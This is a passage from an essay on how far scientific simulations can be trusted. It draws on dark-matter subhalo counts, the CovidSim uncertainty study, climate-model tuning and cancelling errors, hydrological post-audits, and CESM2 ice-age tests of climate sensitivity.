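where N₀ is the number it had when it fell into the host. A clump that started with 100,000 particles becomes unreliable once it has fewer than 800, and one that started with fewer than about 240 is never reliable.

Astronomers still disagree about how much this affects full simulations of the universe. He, Han and Li (2024), in *Why artificial disruption is not a concern for current cosmological simulations*, object that experiments on single clumps are too idealised. They re-examined the detailed Aquarius simulations, found no artificial disruption among clumps that had fallen directly into the main halo during the last ten billion years or so, and concluded that current simulations count clumps reliably. *Universal numerical convergence criteria for subhalo tidal evolution* (2025) largely accepts their explanation of why clumps disappear in Aquarius, but calls their general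 conclusion "misleading and incorrect" and cites an earlier finding that artificial disruption can remove 10 to 20% of clumps. The error may be much larger near the centre of a halo. *Constraints on a dark matter sub-halo near the Sun from pulsar timing* (2025) describes a model in which the count there differs about tenfold between current simulations and one with unlimited resolution. A simulation that counts the clumps in a whole halo adequately might therefore still miscount those near the Sun, and further tests of the law of gravity would not have revealed this.

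### An epidemic model without a tested theory of behaviour

In the spring of 2020 the British government relied partly on an epidemic simulation called CovidSim when it changed its Covid-19 policy to one of suppressing the virus. Researchers at Imperial College London had adapted it from a program for planning against pandemic influenza. It places simulated people in areas that match real population data, and they meet and infect one another at home, school, university and work. It is well established that infections spread through contact, but no tested theory predicts how far people will reduce their contacts when a government asks them to, so modellers have to estimate it.

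Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, examined how much such estimates affect the result. They counted 940 input values, many of which the Covid-19 simulations did not use, such as those for vaccination. With advice from the Imperial team, they explored 60 in preliminary studies and kept the 19 that affected the output most. They gave each a range based on data or expert judgement, treated every value in the range as equally likely, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

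Both scenarios combined case isolation, household quarantine, social distancing, and school and university closures. In the stricter one, distancing and closures began when new intensive-care cases reached 60 a week and stopped when they fell below 15. For this scenario, the Imperial team's original report, Report 9, gave a single estimate of 8,700 deaths. A later version of the program gave 9,500. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and a few unlikely combinations of inputs led to five or six times as many deaths as the report had predicted.

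The researchers measured the uncertainty in each quantity by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio averaged 0.195 for the inputs and 0.610 for predicted deaths, so the model amplified the uncertainty by a factor of about 3.1. In the looser scenario, where the thresholds were 400 and 300 cases, the factor was 2.0. Some amplification is normal, since multiplying 19 independent numbers with that much uncertainty would amplify it about fivefold. But it makes the result of a single run look far too precise. In the looser scenario, the standard run reaches 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but the same model with other reasonable inputs could reach that number in under 200 days.

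Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one: the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), the effect of social distancing on people's contacts, and the delay before cases began to isolate. The latent period mattered mainly at the start. Much of the uncertainty therefore came from human behaviour and how the measures worked, and the modellers had no law comparable to the conservation of energy for either.

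Even the wide ranges from these runs did not match recorded British deaths well. The stricter scenario clearly predicted too few deaths and the looser one did better, but the simulated epidemic started too slowly in both. Varying the inputs could not correct errors in the model structure or in the assumed scenario. Edeling and colleagues stress that Report 9 never claimed that its settings would match the deaths of the following months. Report 9 mainly concluded that the country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. Conclusions this broad can hold despite a threefold error in the number of deaths, but a hospital manager could not rely on a forecast with that error to judge whether intensive-care beds will run out.

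The researchers reproduced the figures in Report 9 exactly, but only on one cloud computing service, and they failed to do so on a Linux machine. This basic check shows that the program can give the same output again, but it provides no evidence that people will behave as the modellers assumed.

### Trusting a program that no one can check line by line

So far, judging a simulation has meant inspecting its links, but no one can follow every step of a large simulation. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a process epistemically opaque. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that scientists can be justified in believing the results anyway. They adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In Goldman's example, someone with a reliable espresso machine can expect the next cup to be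 good. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, holds that a scientist is justified in believing a simulated result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that very different models share
- the record of successes and failures of the methods used to build the simulation
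- the knowledge of experts

Durán and Formanek count verification and validation among the stronger sources and expert knowledge, on its own, among the weaker ones. Unlike Goldman, they also require scientists to give reasons for relying on each source. For instance, a simulation that uses random numbers is no more trustworthy than the program that generates them. Those reasons need further justification in turn, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

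The philosophers John Symons and Jack Horner had already raised a problem with relying on any success rate. A program branches at many points, depending on some condition, and each sequence of branches is a separate path. Just 27 yes-or-no choices in a row produce 134 million paths, which would take more than four years to test at one a second, and scientific programs contain far more choices than that. Symons and Horner argue that testing a sample of the paths is not enough, because software errors are not randomly distributed. A climate program might contain a mistake that takes effect only when the sea is warmer than in any test, so thousands of successful runs would not reveal it. If they are right, the proportion of correct results so far is a poor guide to the proportion in new conditions.

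Symons and the philosopher Ramón Alvarado also question whether a simulation can be trusted because its ingredients are. Beisbart and others have argued that people may rely on simulations much as they rely on their senses or on what others tell them, unless they have a reason for doubt. Symons and Alvarado reply that people trust someone to do mathematics well because of how that person has done before, not just because the rules of mathematics are sound. By the same reasoning, a simulation needs evidence of its own, beyond the standing of its theory and its makers. Alvarado adds that anyone assessing an instrument needs to know how it fails as well as how often. The case of the dark-matter clumps supports his point, since astronomers learned which results to discard only after van den Bosch and Ogiya found out why the clumps broke up.

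Some opaque programs may be trustworthy despite these objections. Weather forecasters have checked their programs thousands of times under conditions much like tomorrow's, so they can judge them by results without following every step. Goldman's theory justifies expecting continued success only in similar situations, and a much warmer climate may not be similar enough. Durán and Formanek say that, because data are scarce, climate simulations are justified largely by expert knowledge. By their own ranking, that is weak justification unless the experts can point to other evidence that their models work.

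## Evidence from past data, and what tuning does to it

People who cannot check a program line by line can still run it for a past period and compare the output with the records. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that a good match proves much less than modellers and government agencies were claiming. Many of their examples concern water moving through rock, which affects the safety of buried nuclear waste. The US Department of Energy, which was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for such waste, defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

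Oreskes and colleagues say that nobody can "verify" such a model, meaning that nobody can show it to be true. This is a much stronger demand than checking that a program solves its equations. They give the example of a person who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. A friend who finds her at home with the paper can't conclude that it is raining, because she might have stayed in even in good weather. Drawing that conclusion would be the mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. It is the same mistake to reason that a true model would match the observations, that this model matches them, and that it must therefore be true.

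Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the answer. Models of nature are open, because they need inputs that scientists only partly know. A groundwater model, for instance, needs a value for how easily water passes through blocks of rock that may be kilometres wide, but geologists usually measure this on a much smaller scale. If they drilled enough closely spaced holes to measure it everywhere, the holes might change the flow. Because modellers have so much choice over inputs, different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel without anyone noticing.

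The logical point is correct, but it applies to every theory about the world. Oreskes and colleagues accept this, writing that no one can ever verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind. Even the agreement between the predicted and measured magnetism of the electron does not prove quantum electrodynamics. The argument therefore gives no reason to trust simulations less than tested theories. Oreskes and colleagues allow that matching observations can confirm a model, in the sense of making it more probable, and that a larger and more varied set of matches confirms it more strongly.

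Many simulations do differ from experimentally tested theories in how modellers obtain a match with the data. Some hydrologists divide their records in two, adjust the model until it fits the first part, and test it on the second. Oreskes and colleagues say the model usually fails this test and the hydrologists adjust it again, so the second part is also used for calibration. They say such a model has "forced empirical adequacy". Physicists could not force their prediction of the electron's magnetism to agree with measurement in this way, because they took the one number they needed, the fine-structure constant, from separate experiments on atoms.

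A model tuned to fit past data closely can still predict badly. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models that researchers had checked some years after calibration, and none had predicted accurately. In several cases the modellers had calibrated with a record too short to cover the range of natural conditions. Five models are too few to give a failure rate, and the result may not carry over to climate models, whose core equations are better established.

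Oreskes and colleagues also warn that observations rest on assumptions, and give as an example the Earth's average temperature, which no thermometer measures. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, describes how researchers combine about a billion local readings, correct for changes such as a new type of instrument, and sometimes estimate values for places without readings. Still, different teams using different methods consistently find that the last decade was about 1°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. The temperature records are therefore not the main reason to doubt what a simulation proves by matching them.

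### How modellers tune a climate model

Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, describe how modellers tune a climate model in stages. They first tune single formulas, for example by running a cloud formula in one column of air and comparing the result with a much finer simulation that computes the clouds directly. Next they tune whole components, such as the atmosphere or the ocean, and finally the complete model.

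Most groups tune the complete model to the same main target, the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. Sunlight brings in about 340 watts per square metre. In today's warming climate, the planet keeps only about half a watt of this, which the ocean absorbs. An error of one watt in a model's balance typically shifts its global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C, about as much as the world has warmed since the nineteenth century. Clouds alone cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, with an uncertainty of several watts. The balance can't be calculated from theory or measured precisely enough, so modellers have to set it themselves.

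Modellers often balance the incoming and outgoing energy by trying different speeds for falling ice crystals. If the crystals fall faster, the model contains less ice cloud. This lets in more sunlight, which warms the model's planet, but also lets more heat escape to space, which cools it. The formula needs one average speed for all the crystals in a grid cell, and nobody can measure that average directly. In the ECHAM model from Hamburg, which Thorsten Mauritsen and others described in 2012, this speed is one of eight cloud properties that modellers frequently tune. The others include how readily cloud water turns into rain and how much of the surrounding air a rising cloud draws in.

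In 2014 Hourdin and colleagues polled 23 modelling centres, and 22 said they adjusted parameters to obtain properties such as a balanced energy budget. The energy balance at the top of the atmosphere was a decisive target for 70% of the centres, and average surface temperature for 26%. A model can have the right average temperature and still warm by the wrong amount when greenhouse gases increase, so it also matters whether centres tune to the warming itself. About 35% of the centres rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing their models, and 30% did not consider it at all. The respondents were attending a workshop on tuning, so they may not represent the whole field.

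Outsiders had little chance of learning any of this. The organisers of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), an international comparison of climate models, did not ask groups to document their tuning for the fifth round. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers saw tuning as tinkering not worth publishing, and may have feared that describing it would help people who dispute climate projections. They asked groups to state, from the sixth round on, how much they had used the observed warming in tuning.

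There is now more information, and it shows that "tuned" and "untuned" are not sharply separate. In a graph of past warming in its 2021 assessment, the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate research, put an asterisk beside each model that its makers had tuned to the observed warming, either directly or through the model's climate sensitivity. Climate sensitivity is the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. Bodas-Salcedo, Gregory and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of large-scale indices of surface temperature during the historical period*, describe what several groups did for the sixth round:

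- The Max Planck Institute in Hamburg reduced its model's climate sensitivity to improve the simulated warming.
- The developers of E3SM, an American model, ran a nearly finished version through the historical period, saw the result, and changed nothing in response.
- A French group did not use historical runs in development, but made about twelve of them and chose which to present first partly by how well they matched key observations.
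- The Met Office did not tune to the historical record, but it made changes to ensure that the total forcing in its model was positive, meaning that the forcing would warm the planet.

The Met Office has since agreed to run historical simulations in the last stage of development, when its modellers can still make changes. For the seventh round, CMIP's *Registering a new item in the EMD* describes a structured record of each model's grids and components and how the components fit together. These details identify a model but don't show whether its developers tuned it to match the observed warming.

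### Errors that cancel

A tuned model can match past warming with the wrong response to greenhouse gases. Hourdin and colleagues give a simple formula for the warming in a model while the forcing gradually increases:

warming ≈ forcing / (heat taken up by the deep ocean per degree + extra heat lost to space per degree)

In the models they discuss, the ocean takes up about 0.5 to 1.2 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, and the planet loses a further 0.6 to 1.8 to space. The sum averages about 2. With the 2003 forcing of 1.7 watts per square metre, the formula gives a warming of 0.85°C.

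The total forcing is also uncertain. Scientists know the contribution of greenhouse gases fairly well, but estimates of the cooling from aerosols vary widely. Aerosols are fine particles in polluted air that offset part of the greenhouse contribution by reflecting sunlight and making clouds brighter. The two models below are invented, but their ocean uptake and heat loss lie within the ranges above.

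| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean uptake per degree | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Heat lost to space per degree | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Greenhouse forcing so far | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Aerosol forcing so far | −0.75 | −1.65 |
| Warming so far | 0.9°C | 0.9°C |
| Warming with greenhouse forcing of 6 and no aerosols | 2.4°C | 4.0°C |

The two models reproduce past average temperatures equally well, so that record cannot show which is right. Model B responds much more strongly to forcing, but cooling from its aerosols has offset the extra warming so far. If greenhouse forcing doubles and the aerosols disappear, Model B warms by 1.6°C more than Model A. Even if the aerosols stay as they are, it warms by 0.8°C more (2.9°C compared with 2.1°C).

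Real models may have contained a pattern of this kind. Hourdin and colleagues report that in 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl found that models with a high climate sensitivity tended to have a small total forcing, and those with a low sensitivity a larger one. Their simulations of past warming therefore agreed more closely than such different models should have. Some groups may have tuned to the warming, deliberately or without realising it, but other researchers have proposed different explanations, and the pattern was less clear in the next generation of models.

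Modellers at the US government's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory showed how easily such a fit can be produced. Their climate model CM3 warmed too little over the twentieth century because aerosols had a strong cooling effect through its clouds. After finishing the model, they tried changing the size at which cloud droplets begin to turn into rain. A smaller size weakened this cooling and brought the warming closer to the temperature record, but it made the model's account of rain less realistic, because observations of real clouds support a larger size.

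Weather forecasters have known for decades that replacing a formula with a better one can make forecasts worse, because the old formula's error had been offsetting an error elsewhere. Hourdin and colleagues warn that heavy tuning can slow progress because a real improvement may then make the results look worse. Tuning can also fit a model too closely to the past record. Natural variation alone can change a century's warming by about 0.1°C in either direction, so once a model is within that margin of the observed warming, further tuning would only fit it to chance.

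One remedy is history matching, in which modellers rule out sets of values that give unacceptable results and keep all the others, instead of searching for the single best set. If they keep several versions that fit the past but predict different futures, as Models A and B do, they can see how much uncertainty the past data leave about the future.

### Using the same data twice

Many scientists and philosophers, including John Worrall, hold that data can support a model only if they are use-novel, meaning they played no part in building or calibrating it. On this view, someone who tunes a model to twentieth-century warming and then cites the match as evidence has counted the same data twice. Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argue instead, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that on a Bayesian account of evidence the same data can properly be used both to calibrate a model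 and to support it.

An invented example shows how. Suppose two rival cloud formulas seem equally probable, and each has a dial with ten equally probable settings. With the first formula, six of the settings reproduce the observed warming. With the second, only two do. The probability of the first formula, given the observed warming, is then

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

The record has ruled out four settings of the first formula and eight of the second, which is calibration. It has also raised the probability of the first formula from 0.5 to 0.75, which is confirmation, without any double counting. The evidence comes from the share of each formula's settings that fit the record. A modeller who picks a good setting for each formula and reports that both tuned versions match the record discards that evidence. Worrall's demand is a sensible precaution against such reports.

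The Bayesian defence depends on starting probabilities that do not already reflect the data. Steele and Werndl themselves stress that no one may use the same data both to set a hypothesis's starting probability and then to raise it. Climate modellers could easily do this by accident, because they all know roughly how much the world has warmed, and some may have chosen which processes to include with that in mind. The philosopher Mathias Frisch adds that people can apply a correct logic badly and exaggerate what the facts support.

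Statistical methods do not settle whether data used to tune a model can also count as evidence for it. Cross-validation fits a model to one part of the data and tests it only on the rest. The Akaike information criterion instead uses all the data for fitting and penalises the model for each adjustable value. The criterion works well for a simple curve, but it is hard to apply to a climate model because it is unclear how many adjustable values to count.

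Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, defends the moderate view that, under certain conditions, which climate modelling meets, a model's success with new data counts for more than its success with data used to tune it. His main reason is that some features that make a model good are hard to detect from outside. If people could look inside a model and see that it represented clouds correctly, it would hardly matter whether its makers had known the data beforehand. Because they cannot, a correct prediction of data that nobody used for tuning is one of the few signs that the model has such features. A match achieved by tuning is a weaker sign, since tuning might have produced it even if the model lacked those features.

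Frisch's point can be put into numbers with the earlier example of drier English summers, where the prediction had a probability of 0.715 before any test. Suppose modellers have tuned to the past record, so that the model would fit it with probability 0.95 if the prediction is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. When the model does fit, the probability becomes

(0.95 × 0.715) / (0.95 × 0.715 + 0.8 × 0.285) ≈ 0.75

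The decent test in the earlier example raised the same figure to 0.96. The fit looks equally good in both cases, but tuning has made a good fit likely even if the prediction is wrong.

A failure to match the record would be stronger evidence than a match. With the same numbers, it would lower the probability from 0.715 to about 0.39. Such failures are common. Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues tested models from the sixth round on the years 1850 to 2014, and about half differed from observed global temperature by more than natural variation and imprecise early measurements alone could produce. The researchers estimated that limit by combining random samples of natural variation and measurement error 10,000 times for each model, taking the natural variation from runs with no change in forcing. Evidently tuning does not allow modellers to match whatever they like. Hourdin and colleagues mention some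 errors that persist through tuning, such as a band of tropical rain that many models simulate on both sides of the equator in the Pacific.

### What a good fit confirms

When a model fits past data, people still disagree about which claim the fit supports. Lloyd (2010), in *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models*, says that it supports the hypothesis that the model resembles the climate in certain respects and to a certain degree, and that each success makes this hypothesis somewhat more credible. Lloyd thought that other philosophers had dwelt on the weaknesses of climate models and neglected their successes.

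Lloyd first answers the worry about tuning with evidence from the tropopause, the boundary between the lower and upper atmosphere. In 2003 Ben Santer and others simulated how its height had changed. The simulation matched the observed rise well when it included greenhouse gases, aerosols and the other known influences, but not when it included only natural influences. Modellers do not use changes in this height to develop their models, so they cannot have tuned the models to match them. The height depends on the air temperature above and below the boundary, so the test is not wholly independent of temperature, but a model tuned only to surface temperature could still easily have failed it.

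Lloyd also relies on the variety of the evidence. A modeller may be able to tune one or two outputs, but the parts of a climate model affect one another, so an adjustment that improves one output often makes others worse. If a model matches average warming, rainfall, winds, ocean temperatures and the seasons, tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole match. The philosopher Branden Fitelson proved that two independent pieces of supporting evidence together support a hypothesis more than either does alone.

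How much additional evidence helps depends on how strong each piece is. A single tuned fit raised 0.715 to 0.75, and a second of the same strength, if independent, would raise it to 0.78. It would take about thirteen such fits to reach 0.96, the figure after one decent test. The fits may not be independent, since a wrong cloud formula can affect sunlight, rain and ocean temperature together. Lloyd's argument is therefore most convincing when modellers did not tune the model to produce the additional fits. Lloyd also gives weight to direct measurements of a model's ingredients. For example, ground and satellite instruments have confirmed that models use realistic values for water vapour, and this support does not depend on how well the model's output fits the data.

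Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, objects to the idea of confirming a model. Modellers knowingly make some false assumptions in order to simplify, so it makes little sense to gather evidence that the whole model is true. The idea can also mislead, because people who hear that observations have confirmed a model may trust all its results, including those that the simplifications have made inaccurate. Parker recommends testing whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose, such as predicting whether a hurricane will raise the sea above a dangerous level at certain places within 48 hours. Adequacy also depends on who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances. For example, an accurate model is inadequate if it runs too slowly to produce a forecast before the storm arrives.

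On this view, cancelling errors are not always a fault. A storm model with two errors is adequate if they offset each other every time forecasters use it. Models A and B are both adequate for reproducing the warming so far, but at most one of them is adequate for predicting the warming after the aerosols have gone. Users therefore need to know both whether a model contains cancelling errors and whether those errors will still cancel under the conditions they want to predict.

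Lloyd, like Parker, ties confirmation to particular respects and purposes. They differ mainly on how far success in one respect should raise confidence in another, and the tests by Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues support Parker's caution. Three quarters of the models passed a test on the temperature difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, and about half passed on global temperature, but all of them simulated the pattern of tropical sea temperatures poorly. That pattern strongly affects regional rainfall, so having some confidence in a model's predictions of global warming does not by itself justify confidence in its predictions of drought.

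For long-range predictions, scientists can test a model's adequacy only indirectly, as in a Dutch study from 2014 that Parker discusses. Marjolijn Haasnoot and others wanted to compare policies against flood and drought in the Rhine delta up to 2100. They checked whether their model, when run for past years, correctly showed lake levels above or below the point where damage begins. They also altered the dikes in the model and asked experts whether the simulated reduction in flood damage was plausible. The model did well, and they concluded it was adequate. Parker observes that they did not explain why these checks together were enough. The checks on past years used the climate of those years, and the experts had no experience of the climate of 2100.

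The philosopher Joel Katzav argues that, because of this difficulty, climate models usually cannot be tested for adequacy. Katzav thinks it is far from clear which observations today could show that a model is adequate for predicting the climate of 2100, and that evidence can at most establish that the models describe a range of possible futures. On this view, planners could treat the figure of 29% less summer rain in England as one possible outcome, but not as the middle of a range of probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia replies that scientists test adequacy successfully in many fields, for instance by showing that the simple ideal gas model is good enough for some uses, and that whether they can do so for climate depends on the case. Katzav's conclusion fits detailed local rainfall better than global warming, where well-understood physics supports the expectation that temperatures will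 keep rising.

Scientists could more easily justify confidence in a prediction if they knew which part of a model had produced its past success, because they could then ask whether that part will keep working. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that identifying that part is very difficult, and may be impossible, in complex climate models. Modellers write the atmosphere, the ocean and the clouds as separate pieces of code, but they adjust the pieces to work together, so no one can judge how well a piece performs on its own. The trouble modellers have when they replace one formula with a better one supports this argument.

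Modellers can, however, run the atmosphere or the ocean alone, then run them together, and compare the results. The Internet Encyclopedia says many new comparison projects are designed to do this. Modellers can also measure a single process. The temperature record alone favoured the version of the Princeton model with the smaller droplets, but observations of the droplets themselves showed that this version matched the warming for the wrong reason.

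## Tests outside the conditions a model was fitted to

A model that matches the record for the wrong reason may fail only when conditions change, so anyone who wants a prediction for new conditions needs to know how the model performs in conditions unlike those used to calibrate it. In an invented example from hydrology, a river basin receives between 1,050 and 1,150 mm of rain in its wet years. One formula calculates the amount reaching the river as half of the rain. Another calculates it as the rain minus a fixed 550 mm a year lost to evaporation and plants.

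| Rain (mm) | River flow if half the rain runs off | River flow if 550 mm is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 525 | 500 |
| 1,100 | 550 | 550 |
| 1,150 | 575 | 600 |
| 700 | 350 | 150 |

In the wet years the formulas differ by at most 5%, which errors in measuring rain and flow could easily hide. In a dry year the first formula gives more than twice as much water as the second, so data from one dry year would probably distinguish between them even though a long record of wet years might never do so.

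### Fitting to wet years and testing on dry ones

Hydrologists have had a standard design for such tests since the 1980s. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a hierarchy in which the test becomes harder as the task does:

- If conditions will stay the same, hydrologists use the ordinary test that divides the record in two.
- If the river has no gauge, they fit the model to one similar basin and test it on another.
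- If the climate will change, they divide the record by climate. For a drier future they fit the model to wet years and test it on dry ones, and for a wetter future they do the reverse.
- If the river has no gauge and the climate will change, they fit the model to wet years in one basin and test it on dry years in another, or the reverse.

The test for a changing climate is called a differential split-sample test. Klemeš said that passing it is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate.

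Broderick and colleagues (2016) applied the differential test to six models and 37 Irish river basins, using the wettest and driest years on record. How well a model performed under the changed conditions varied with the basin, the choice of years and the measure of error. They also note that in earlier tests of this kind, the best parameter values depended on the climate of the years used for fitting, because different processes are active in wet and dry years. Several other studies have found that models perform worse when fitted to wet years and tested on dry ones than the reverse, and that they then tend to predict too much water, as the first formula in the table does.

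Behfar, Booij and Nourani more recently compared two conceptual models, which represent a basin as a few connected stores of water, with two models that learn the link between rain and flow from data. The latter were an older type of neural network and a deep-learning model. Both kinds of model captured the river's response to rain, but the conceptual models did better in the differential test. Their simple representation of where the water goes apparently helped somewhat when the climate changed.

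Hydrologists can only run this test with the dry years they have on record. A record may contain single summers as dry as the average that the Met Office projects for England in the 2080s under high emissions, but probably not twenty in a row. Passing the test supports using the model modestly outside the range of conditions it was fitted to, but the projection may require using it much further outside that range.

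### Going back to the well

Hydrologists can also test a model with a post-audit, in which they return to a site years after a forecast and compare the forecast with what happened. By then people have usually pumped more water or changed how they use the land, so the comparison tests the model under new conditions.

One groundwater model was used to forecast how far water levels would fall in central Arizona, where farmers pumped heavily for irrigation. The modeller calibrated it with about 40 years of records, ending in 1964, and predicted the next ten years. Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, compared the predictions with measurements from 77 wells and found that the predicted fall was, on average, 22 metres too large.

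A wrong assumption about pumping isn't a fault in the model, just as a wrong assumption about emissions isn't a fault in a climate model. In Arizona the modeller had assumed too much pumping, which accounted for the average error. But the wells with the worst predictions were not generally in the places where the assumed pumping was most wrong, so Konikow suspected the model's structure as well. The model treated a three-dimensional body of water as two-dimensional, and it left out the sinking of the land, which happens as clay compacts and releases water.

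The error in a North Dakota model clearly came from its structure. The model predicted that 98 to 99% of the water pumped from the Sundre aquifer would leak down from the water-bearing layer above it. *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota* put the true share at 33%. Another 35 to 53% had flowed in sideways through the aquifer itself, and the rest came from storage or bedrock. Adjusting the leakage rate alone would not have added the missing sideways flow to the model.

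A forecast can also succeed by luck. In 1965, modellers forecast how far water levels in Nebraska's Blue River basin would fall by 1982. According to the US Geological Survey's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources*, the forecast and measured falls were roughly similar in size, although the modellers had greatly underestimated the demand for irrigation. With the true demand, the model would have forecast larger falls, so another error must have offset this one.

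*The conceptualization model problem* (Bredehoeft, 2005) gives the best available estimate of how often a model's structure is wrong. The structure depends largely on the conceptual model, which is the hydrologist's picture of the site, such as which layers carry water and where it enters. Bredehoeft found that new data invalidated this picture, which he calls a "surprise", in 20 to 30% of analyses. He stresses that the data are limited. The rate could be too low, because nobody discovers a wrong picture without collecting new data, or too high, because hydrologists may be more likely to write up a surprise. Mary Anderson and William Woessner reviewed the published post-audits in 1992 and attributed the failures partly to wrong conceptual models and partly to wrong assumptions about future pumping and other stresses.

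Calibration often fails to expose a wrong conceptual model (Bredehoeft 2003, *From Models to Performance Assessment*). Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) used three sites, including salt beds in New Mexico, to argue in *Ground-water models cannot be validated* that hydrologists should stop using the word "validation".

*Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions* examined a Danish model that had predicted how much water people would need to pump to lower a shallow water table. The prediction was close to the observed amount. But when the researchers revised the conceptual model and recalibrated it with newer data, they found that the original modellers had understated the uncertainty, so the forecast was less well supported than its original uncertainty range suggested.

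### Simulating an ice age

Climate scientists cannot yet check their projections for 2100, but they can test a model on climates far outside the range of the thermometer record. The clearest case is CESM2, the second version of the Community Earth System Model, built at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. CESM2 reproduced the amount of twentieth-century warming well and matched many present-day observations better than its predecessor. Its climate sensitivity was 5.3°C, whereas most leading models had for decades given values between 1.5 and 4.5°C.

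Researchers first ran CESM2 for the Early Eocene, a hot period about 50 million years ago. *Simulation of the Eocene hothouse climate using CESM2* (Zhu, 2023) estimates that carbon dioxide was then about 1,500 parts per million and the world about 14°C warmer than in preindustrial times. UCAR's *Simulation of past climate shows recent models may be too sensitive* (2020) reports that the simulation was at least 6°C warmer than geological evidence indicates. Simulated land temperatures in the tropics exceeded 55°C, too hot for photosynthesis, although fossils show that rainforests grew there. An earlier version of the model, with a climate sensitivity of 4.2°C, simulated the period remarkably well.

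The weak point in this evidence against CESM2 is the estimate of Eocene carbon dioxide. The oldest air trapped in ice cores is far younger than the Eocene, so scientists have to infer the level from the chemistry of old sediments and from fossil plants. CESM2 warms by 5.3°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, so its 6°C excess would disappear if the true level had been a little less than half the assumed one. The real climate would then have been about as sensitive as CESM2, and the test would support the model.

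Scientists can directly measure the carbon dioxide level in the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, because ice cores preserve air from that time. It was 190 parts per million. They estimate from chemical traces of past sea temperatures that the world was 5.6°C colder than before industrialization, with a 95% range of 4.4 to 6.8°C. *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021) reports that the climate model CESM2 simulated a cooling of more than 11°C. The uncertainty in the temperature estimate is too small to explain the whole difference.

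Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022), in *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2*, then looked for the cause. They replaced the new cloud formulas one at a time with older ones, changed no other settings in the ice-age runs, and simulated a century of ice-age climate with each version. They used a coarser grid than the earlier test, and the standard version was still cooling when the century ended, which helps explain why it cooled by less than 11°C. They calculated the sensitivities with a simplified ocean, which gives 6.1°C for the standard model instead of 5.3°C.

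| Version of the clouds | Ice-age cooling (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CESM2 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Old formulas for turbulence and shallow cloud | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Old formula for the growth of droplets and crystals | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Old formula for the formation of ice | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| New formulas, without the cap on ice crystals | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| The same, with shorter time steps | 6.4 | 4.0 |

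The old formulas simulated the ice age better, but the new ones had more physics behind them, so Zhu and colleagues looked for a fault in the new ones. They found a cap on the number of ice crystals in a cloud. Programmers had written it for an older formula with half-hour time steps, and nobody had updated it to count crystals from the new sources. Removing the cap improved the simulated ice age but produced about ten times as many crystals as observed in some clouds. Shortening the cloud time step from 600 to 75 seconds removed most of the excess, and still shorter steps changed little. The test against a past climate revealed a leftover piece of code and an error in solving the equations, neither of which had been found by comparing the model with the twentieth-century record.

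After minor retuning, the corrected model had a sensitivity of 3.9°C, compared with 5.3°C for the original, calculated in the same way. It still reproduced the observed warming of about 1.1°C between 1850 and 2014. Aerosols cooled the simulated climate less through their effect on clouds, by 1.3 watts per square metre instead of 1.7. The two versions of CESM2 are a real example of a pair like the invented Models A and B.

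Simulating an ice age helps test a model's predictions of a hotter world only to the extent that the same processes control both. Among the model versions Zhu and colleagues tried, those that cooled most in the ice age also tended to warm most when carbon dioxide doubled, with a correlation of 0.93. All were variants of one model, so models with a different structure might not show the same link. The ice-age simulations also left out changes in dust, and letting the vegetation respond added more than a degree of cooling that the researchers could not check. They chose the corrections because these improved the ice-age simulation, so the ice age is no longer a use-novel test of the new version. They planned to test that version next on the Eocene.

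### Weather models that learn from data

Machine-learned weather models depend even more on the conditions they were fitted to. Most are trained on past weather to predict how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, rather than solving governing equations. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based forecasting model. Once trained, the models run many thousands of times faster than conventional ones and often forecast ordinary weather better.

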